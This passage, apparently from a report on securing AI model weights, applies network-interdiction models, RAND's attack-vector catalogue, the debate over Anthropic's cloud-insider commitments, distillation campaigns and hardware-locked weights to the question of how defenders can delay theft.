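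Assuming that the defender sees the whole route is optimistic. In *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback* (2021), the defender learns only the total length of the attacker's route, much as a company might learn that files had left without finding out how. Learning can then take a very large number of rounds. The paper shows that if the feedback randomly reveals somewhat more of the route, the expected number of rounds grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

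These results are all about the long run, but a thief who gets a full set of weights out in the first round doesn't need a second. Learning therefore can't make up for a bad first plan, though it can still help the defender after a failed attempt or during a slow theft in which each day's transfer counts as a trip.

### Why a strategic attacker takes a longer route

Borrero and colleagues assume that the attacker always takes the shortest open route. That is best for the current trip, but it shows the defender which arcs matter. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, by Ketkov and Prokopyev, examines an attacker who also plans for later trips.

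In their example, the attacker travels twice from node 1 to node 4 in a five-node network. The shortest route, through nodes 2 and 3, has length 3. Two other routes, one through node 2 alone and one through node 3 alone, have length 4. The remaining routes are much longer, say 20. The defender starts with no map and can block two arcs per round.

| Attacker | First trip | Arcs the defender then blocks | Second trip | Total |
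|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1→2→3→4, length 3 | 1→2 and 3→4 | 1→5→4, length 20 | 23 |
| Strategic | 1→2→4, length 4 | 1→2 and 2→4 | 1→3→4, length 4 | 8 |

The shortest route contains an arc from each of the two next-best routes, so an attacker who uses it lets the defender block all three at once. The strategic attacker accepts one extra unit of length on the first trip, which hides arc 3→4 from the defender and saves 16 units on the second trip. Everything the defender has seen is true, but it is incomplete, so the defender closes the wrong arcs.

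Ketkov and Prokopyev proved that, in the two-round case with no initial map and no ties between routes, the attacker's best choice is either the greedy one or two different routes that each share arcs with the shortest route. With the second option, the attacker never uses the shortest route itself. If the defender can block only one arc, the greedy choice is best.

The benefit may not last. In a second example on the same network, where the defender starts with a partial map, the strategic attacker saves 15 units in total whether there are two rounds or two hundred. Its strategy delays the defender's learning by one round, after which both attackers incur 20 units per trip. That saving would matter little to a smuggler who makes many trips, but it could be decisive for a thief who needs only two good ones.

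Finding the best sequence of routes is NP-hard, even for two rounds on networks where the defender's own problem is easy. Ketkov and Prokopyev therefore tested a rule of thumb that looks two rounds ahead. They ran it on three families of random networks: layered networks, networks with arcs placed uniformly at random, and networks with a few highly connected hubs. The table covers ten rounds. Each cell gives the share of networks on which the strategic attacker did better than the greedy one, then the share on which the strategic attacker did worse. The two tied on the rest.

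| Arcs blocked per round | Layered | Uniform | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 0.4% | 1% / 0% | 3% / 0.6% |
| 5 | 44% / 22% | 25% / 14% | 40% / 22% |
| 10 | 62% / 24% | 42% / 18% | 58% / 22% |

The results were similar when the defender's measurements of newly seen arcs were off by up to 20%. These figures show how often strategy helped, but not how large the savings were.

An attacker gains more from acting strategically when the defender has more resources. A defender who can block many arcs learns quickly from a greedy attacker, which gives the attacker a stronger reason to keep some routes in reserve. Ketkov and Prokopyev conclude that a well-resourced defender can't simply keep blocking whatever looks worst on the current map. Their model doesn't cover alternatives, because its defender is always greedy. A security team that catches an intruder at one exit would be wrong to assume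 that closing it solves the problem, because the intruder may have a better one.

### Randomised and moving controls

A defender who worries about being studied can also randomise where the controls go. *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (Holzmann, 2019) analysed a defender who chooses probabilities for the controls' positions. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the actual positions, and takes the route with the smallest expected length. Holzmann and Smith (2021) later published the work in a journal as *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*.

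Holzmann's example has three routes and two interdictions:

| Route | No interdiction | Best fixed plan | Randomised plan, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through node *a* | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.43 |
| Through node *b* | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.52 |
| Direct | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.15 |
| Attacker's best route | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.43 |

Randomising raises the attacker's expected path length by 13%. It helps because the defender can interdict one route with probability one half and another with probability one twentieth, instead of having to either interdict a route or leave it alone. If every further interdiction of an arc adds the same length, the problem becomes a linear program and is easy to solve, as it was in Fulkerson and Harding's model, where the defender lengthens arcs by small amounts.

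The problem becomes NP-hard again if repeated controls on one arc reinforce each other, or if each adds less than the one before, as might happen with two filters that detect the same pattern. For controls with such diminishing returns, Holzmann gives a fast method that always achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected length. In tests on random networks of 10 to 80 nodes, a general-purpose solver usually returned answers for the smallest networks in under two seconds, but without proof that they were optimal.

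The 5.43 is an average. In the example, there is a 36% chance that neither interdiction lands on the route through *a*, and the attacker then gets out at 4.5, which is less than the fixed plan guarantees. Randomising also helps only if the attacker can't see the day's positions before setting out, because each day's draw is itself a fixed plan, and no fixed plan in this example forces more than 4.8. Keeping a draw secret for a day is easier than keeping a permanent plan secret for years, and a leaked position soon goes out of date.

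For the maximum-flow model, *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) shows that if the defender can remove Γ arcs, a randomised plan still lets through at least 1/(Γ + 1) of the flow that the best fixed plan would allow, or a third with two removals. This limit doesn't carry over to path length, where the benefit of randomising ranged from none to very large in the Active Directory experiments by Guo and colleagues.

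Ketkov and Prokopyev describe a 2016 model by Sefair and Smith in which the defender may interdict more arcs each time the attacker reaches a node, and the attacker may change course in response. This is closer to how a security team behaves during an intrusion than a model with fixed controls, but it requires the team to know where the intruder is, which is often the hardest part.

### The price of another move

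The attacker may also get a second move after the defender has committed, for example by developing a new tool that makes a difficult step easy. Holzmann models this by letting the attacker shorten some arcs before travelling, without the defender knowing how many. The method returns a list of plans rather than a single best one, and no plan on the list is beaten by another for every possible number of improvements. If one plan holds an ordinary attacker for 20 days but an attacker with one new tool for only 5, and another plan holds them for 15 and 12 days, the defender has to decide which attacker to worry about.

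Long lists of trade-offs take time to produce. Holzmann tested ten networks of 100 nodes, built by joining pieces in series and in parallel, with ten interdictions and fifty possible levels of attacker improvement. A general method solved none of them in half an hour. A method designed for this type of network solved nine and found between 7 and 80 distinct trade-offs in each.

An intruder might secure some arcs before the defender acts, perhaps by creating spare accounts so that revoking one permission no longer closes the connection. The game then has three stages: the attacker secures some arcs, the defender interdicts others, and the attacker travels. Researchers usually study this game with the roles reversed, as a utility protecting its supply routes against sabotage, but the mathematics is the same.

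*On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) shows that the three-stage game is among the hardest problems in the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Checking that a proposed set of secured arcs preserves a short route, whatever the defender then closes, means solving an interdiction problem that is already NP-hard. The maximum-flow version of the game is also among the hardest problems in that higher class.

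The proof uses a chain of links, each with a quick route and a slower bypass. Closing a quick route uses part of the defender's budget, and closing a bypass would exceed it. Choosing the closures that add the most delay within the budget is a knapsack problem. The traveller moves first and decides which closures the defender will not be allowed to make.

The main consequence for the defender is that Israeli and Wood's method of merging both sides' decisions into one compact program no longer works. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues note that three-stage games of this kind have no such compact version and need more elaborate methods that break the problem into pieces. Punla-Green and colleagues could merge their three levels only because the last two were easy to solve. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues also show that the difficulty of a related knapsack game can keep rising through the levels of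 the polynomial hierarchy as the two sides take more turns.

A company can avoid the third stage by assuming that an intruder has already secured every arc that an intruder could secure. This leaves a two-stage problem on the remaining arcs. The resulting plan may be more cautious than necessary, but its guaranteed minimum holds whichever of the securable arcs the intruder actually secured.

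## Which thefts never cross a guarded network connection?

Interdiction guarantees a minimum route length only for routes on the defender's map. A map of network connections leaves out burglars, bribed employees and suppliers who ship tampered equipment. It also leaves out two kinds of loss in which nobody copies the weights.

### How much of RAND's catalogue concerns the network?

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. It included a vector if it found a real attack of that kind, if most experts who commented thought one likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. It scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, where 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success and 5 means more than 80%.

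The table counts the vectors that score 4 or 5, which means a chance above 60%. Each column covers the attackers that a system at that security level should stop. SL1 has no column because no vector scores above 3 for amateurs.

| Category | Vectors | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
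| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

The nine categories mostly describe ways of getting closer to the weights, so none is specifically about egress. The top four rows cover ordinary computer intrusion and hold 15 vectors, or 39% of the total. An intruder who gets in this way usually still has to send the weights out over a network, so egress controls are a last chance to stop the theft.

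The bottom three rows also hold 15 vectors. These exploit buildings, suppliers and people, and don't have to end at a network exit. Someone in the building may be able to carry out a storage device, and someone who runs the egress controls may be able to turn them off. Even the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which removes every outside network connection, allows staff to carry data out of an enclave on encrypted media.

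For criminal groups and insiders (SL3), five computer-intrusion vectors score 4 or 5, as do five that involve buildings, suppliers or people. For the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5), the counts rise to 11 and 13. Nine vectors have the lowest score at SL3 but a higher one for states, and six of them involve premises or people. (RAND's text gives eight, but its table lists nine.) A network map is therefore least complete against the most capable states, which a company has most reason to fear.

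For these scores, RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing a model. The experts agreed much less about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence than about ordinary digital attacks, so the estimates are weakest for the routes that a network map omits.

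RAND does not appear to have revised the catalogue for weights since 2024 or published a standard for SL3. Its newest related work, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, adapts the 2024 catalogue to research secrets.

### Insiders and cloud partners

Insider threats were one of the few subjects on which RAND's experts moved towards agreement. They generally considered insiders a significant risk that deserved significant effort. But it is not obvious who counts as an insider when a company's weights run on someone else's computers.

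Anthropic's critics and staff argued about this in public in late 2025, after Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, published a post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's published set of safety commitments. The version then in force promised strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams.

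Habryka reasoned that weights can be no more secure than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic's weights run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, and he wanted to know whether the written commitment meant anything. He didn't expect a theft of this kind, and gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

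Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with access to the systems that process weights. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, replied that he read "insider" as including people at partner companies. He thought this a natural category, since people with authorised access are hard to guard against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. His main worry was that individuals and small terrorist groups would misuse models of that generation, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

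Habryka objected that this reading stretched the exclusion from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. He clarified that partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were within the policy's scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that this judgement wasn't his to make. The exchange ended with Habryka saying that the clarification strengthened his case, because most of the people he had in mind now fell under Anthropic's promise.

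The disagreement was partly technical. Another participant pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which gives Amazon's staff no mechanism for reading customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Both points can be true, because a system that stops administrators from logging in can still be vulnerable to a laboratory that takes the chip apart.

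Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so the old wording now matters less. The problem for interdiction remains, because a cloud provider's employee may start beyond the exits that the AI company guards. The length of that employee's route depends on the provider's hardware protections and the consequences of being caught, which would be severe for a large public company. The AI company can choose its providers carefully and negotiate its contracts, but it can't lengthen this route by tightening its own egress controls.

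Smaller partners can also provide a way in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is different from having its weights, but the group did get past the restriction on who could use it.

### Losing a model's abilities without losing its weights

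Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use with their own models. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission, because the competitor gets some of the original model's abilities without accessing its weights.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. A White House memo had made a similar accusation in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the resulting models appeared to match American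 ones at a fraction of the cost.

The controls that protect weights do little against distillation. Ten billion tokens of plain text come to roughly 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of a one-terabyte set of weights, and they leave as millions of ordinary answers. A bandwidth limit loose enough for paying customers will let them through. Checking that the model really wrote the answers doesn't help either, because those answers are what a distiller wants.

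The agencies describe an attacker who reroutes, much like the one in the interdiction model. The companies allegedly spread their requests over the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when one pathway was blocked. The agencies therefore recommend that providers share information as well as look for suspicious accounts. In the model, a cut would have to include controls at several companies, and a developer that blocks its own interface may only divert the traffic to a reseller.

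Their remaining recommendation is to subtly alter the answers to requests that look like distillation, making those answers less useful as training data. This reduces the attacker's reward without lengthening the route. A shortest-path model has no term for the reward, but a defender could approximate the reduction as an increase in the number of answers the distiller needs.

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists distillation as an AI-specific attack, with a score of only 2 for standard state operations and 3 for top-priority ones. The scores measure progress towards stealing weights, so the 2026 accusations don't directly contradict them. RAND also marked distillation as an attack whose nature could change very quickly.

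The other loss is **research insights**, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief who steals a training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can apply it to every later model.

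Their catalogue has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Ten concern ordinary computer intrusion, down from 15 in the list for weights. Another 20 concern premises, suppliers and people, up from 15. Six vectors are new, including risks from former employees and from people who draw out secrets in conversation. The experts in the study rated human intelligence as the most important threat. They considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs, mostly because of mistakes by the defender's staff.

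The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and machines hold a complete insight. Like interdiction, it removes connections, but these are connections between colleagues. AI tools can undo it. For example, an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted work to someone who shouldn't see it. Information can also leak without an AI assistant. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

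### Can a bribe be an arc?

An arc in the formula can represent something other than a network cable. Attack graphs already use arcs for permissions and software flaws, and a bribe can be an arc too, since it has a price, takes time and may fail. A defender could draw an arc from an outsider to an employee's access, give it a length in money or risk, and use the program to compare it with the network routes.

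RAND's scores can provide rough starting values for arc lengths. In the reliability model, where an arc's length is −log of the chance of success, a score of 4 gives a length between 0.22 and 0.51, and a score of 1 gives at least 1.61, with no upper limit. These values rely on RAND's assumption that the victim has basic security, and they apply to a single attempt. A method that works 5% of the time gets the lowest score, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

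Even rough estimates of route length can show that a plan is badly balanced. Suppose egress controls have raised the shortest network route to 45 days of work, but corrupting an employee and carrying out a drive would take 20 days. Improving the egress controls further would not delay a thief willing to use either route, and a map with only network connections would not show this.

Vetting staff makes bribery, extortion and planting a false employee harder, so one control affects many arcs, as a software update does. The model can represent this by using the same yes-or-no choice in the constraints for every arc the control affects and counting its cost once. The added lengths are still linear in the defender's choices, so Israeli and Wood's conversion to one program still works. However, finding the cheapest complete cut is no longer an ordinary minimum-cut problem, because its cost is no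 longer the sum of separate arc costs.

Insiders are harder to represent. In the interdiction model, a control stays in place once the defender has paid for it, but a corrupt administrator may be able to remove several at once. The defender would have to represent each such person as a route that bypasses every control they can change. Distillation and leaked insights also need their own sinks, since neither ends with a copy of the weights. If all three losses shared a sink, an imitation of the AI model would count as equivalent to the model itself.

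Unknown routes are the hardest to include. No one can estimate the length of a route they haven't thought of, and RAND assumes that such routes exist. Many of its examples are techniques that states developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before the victim notices. A defender could add one arc from source to sink to represent everything unknown, and guess its length. If the guess is 20 days, lengthening the mapped routes beyond 20 days would not make the shortest path any longer. This can keep the defender from overspending on known exits, but it doesn't help them find or close the unknown route.

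### Locking the weights to approved hardware

Some measures protect the file itself, so they can work even when the interdiction model omits the thief's route. If the stolen copy is encrypted, the thief still needs the key. In the model, obtaining the key is an extra arc after every exit, including exits the defender doesn't know about.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a recent standard from OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing. It is meant to protect the weights of models that run on customers' machines. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves cryptographically that its hardware and software meet the developer's conditions. A separate service, the key broker, checks the proof and, if everything matches, releases a key that only that machine can use. The developer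 can withdraw access later.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but outsiders can check much less. The public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics chip. Anyone relying on the system would have to test it on the hardware they plan to use.

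The lock also has a weakness that better software can't fix. The broker cannot distinguish a genuine machine from an attacker who has extracted that machine's signing key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Assuming the protection is in place, RAND gave attacks that penetrate hardware security a score of 1 for all attackers up to SL3, 2 for standard state operations and 3, or a 40–60% chance, for top-priority ones. Equipment can also leak information through the signals it emits, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified sites.

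Of the alternatives, the secure weight module is still only a proposal, and a forensic watermark doesn't delay a thief. From SL3 upward, RAND recommends a more conventional measure, a copy-resistant interface that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. RAND points out that most people who work with weights need to run the model or experiment with it, not read the full file. Removing their ability to read it leaves fewer employees whom a thief would gain from bribing. The interface would also complement a hardware lock, which protects a copy that has left the building but not one that an authorised person can read in decrypted form.

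None of these measures stops distillation, because the approved hardware is supposed to give answers to anyone who can pass as a customer.
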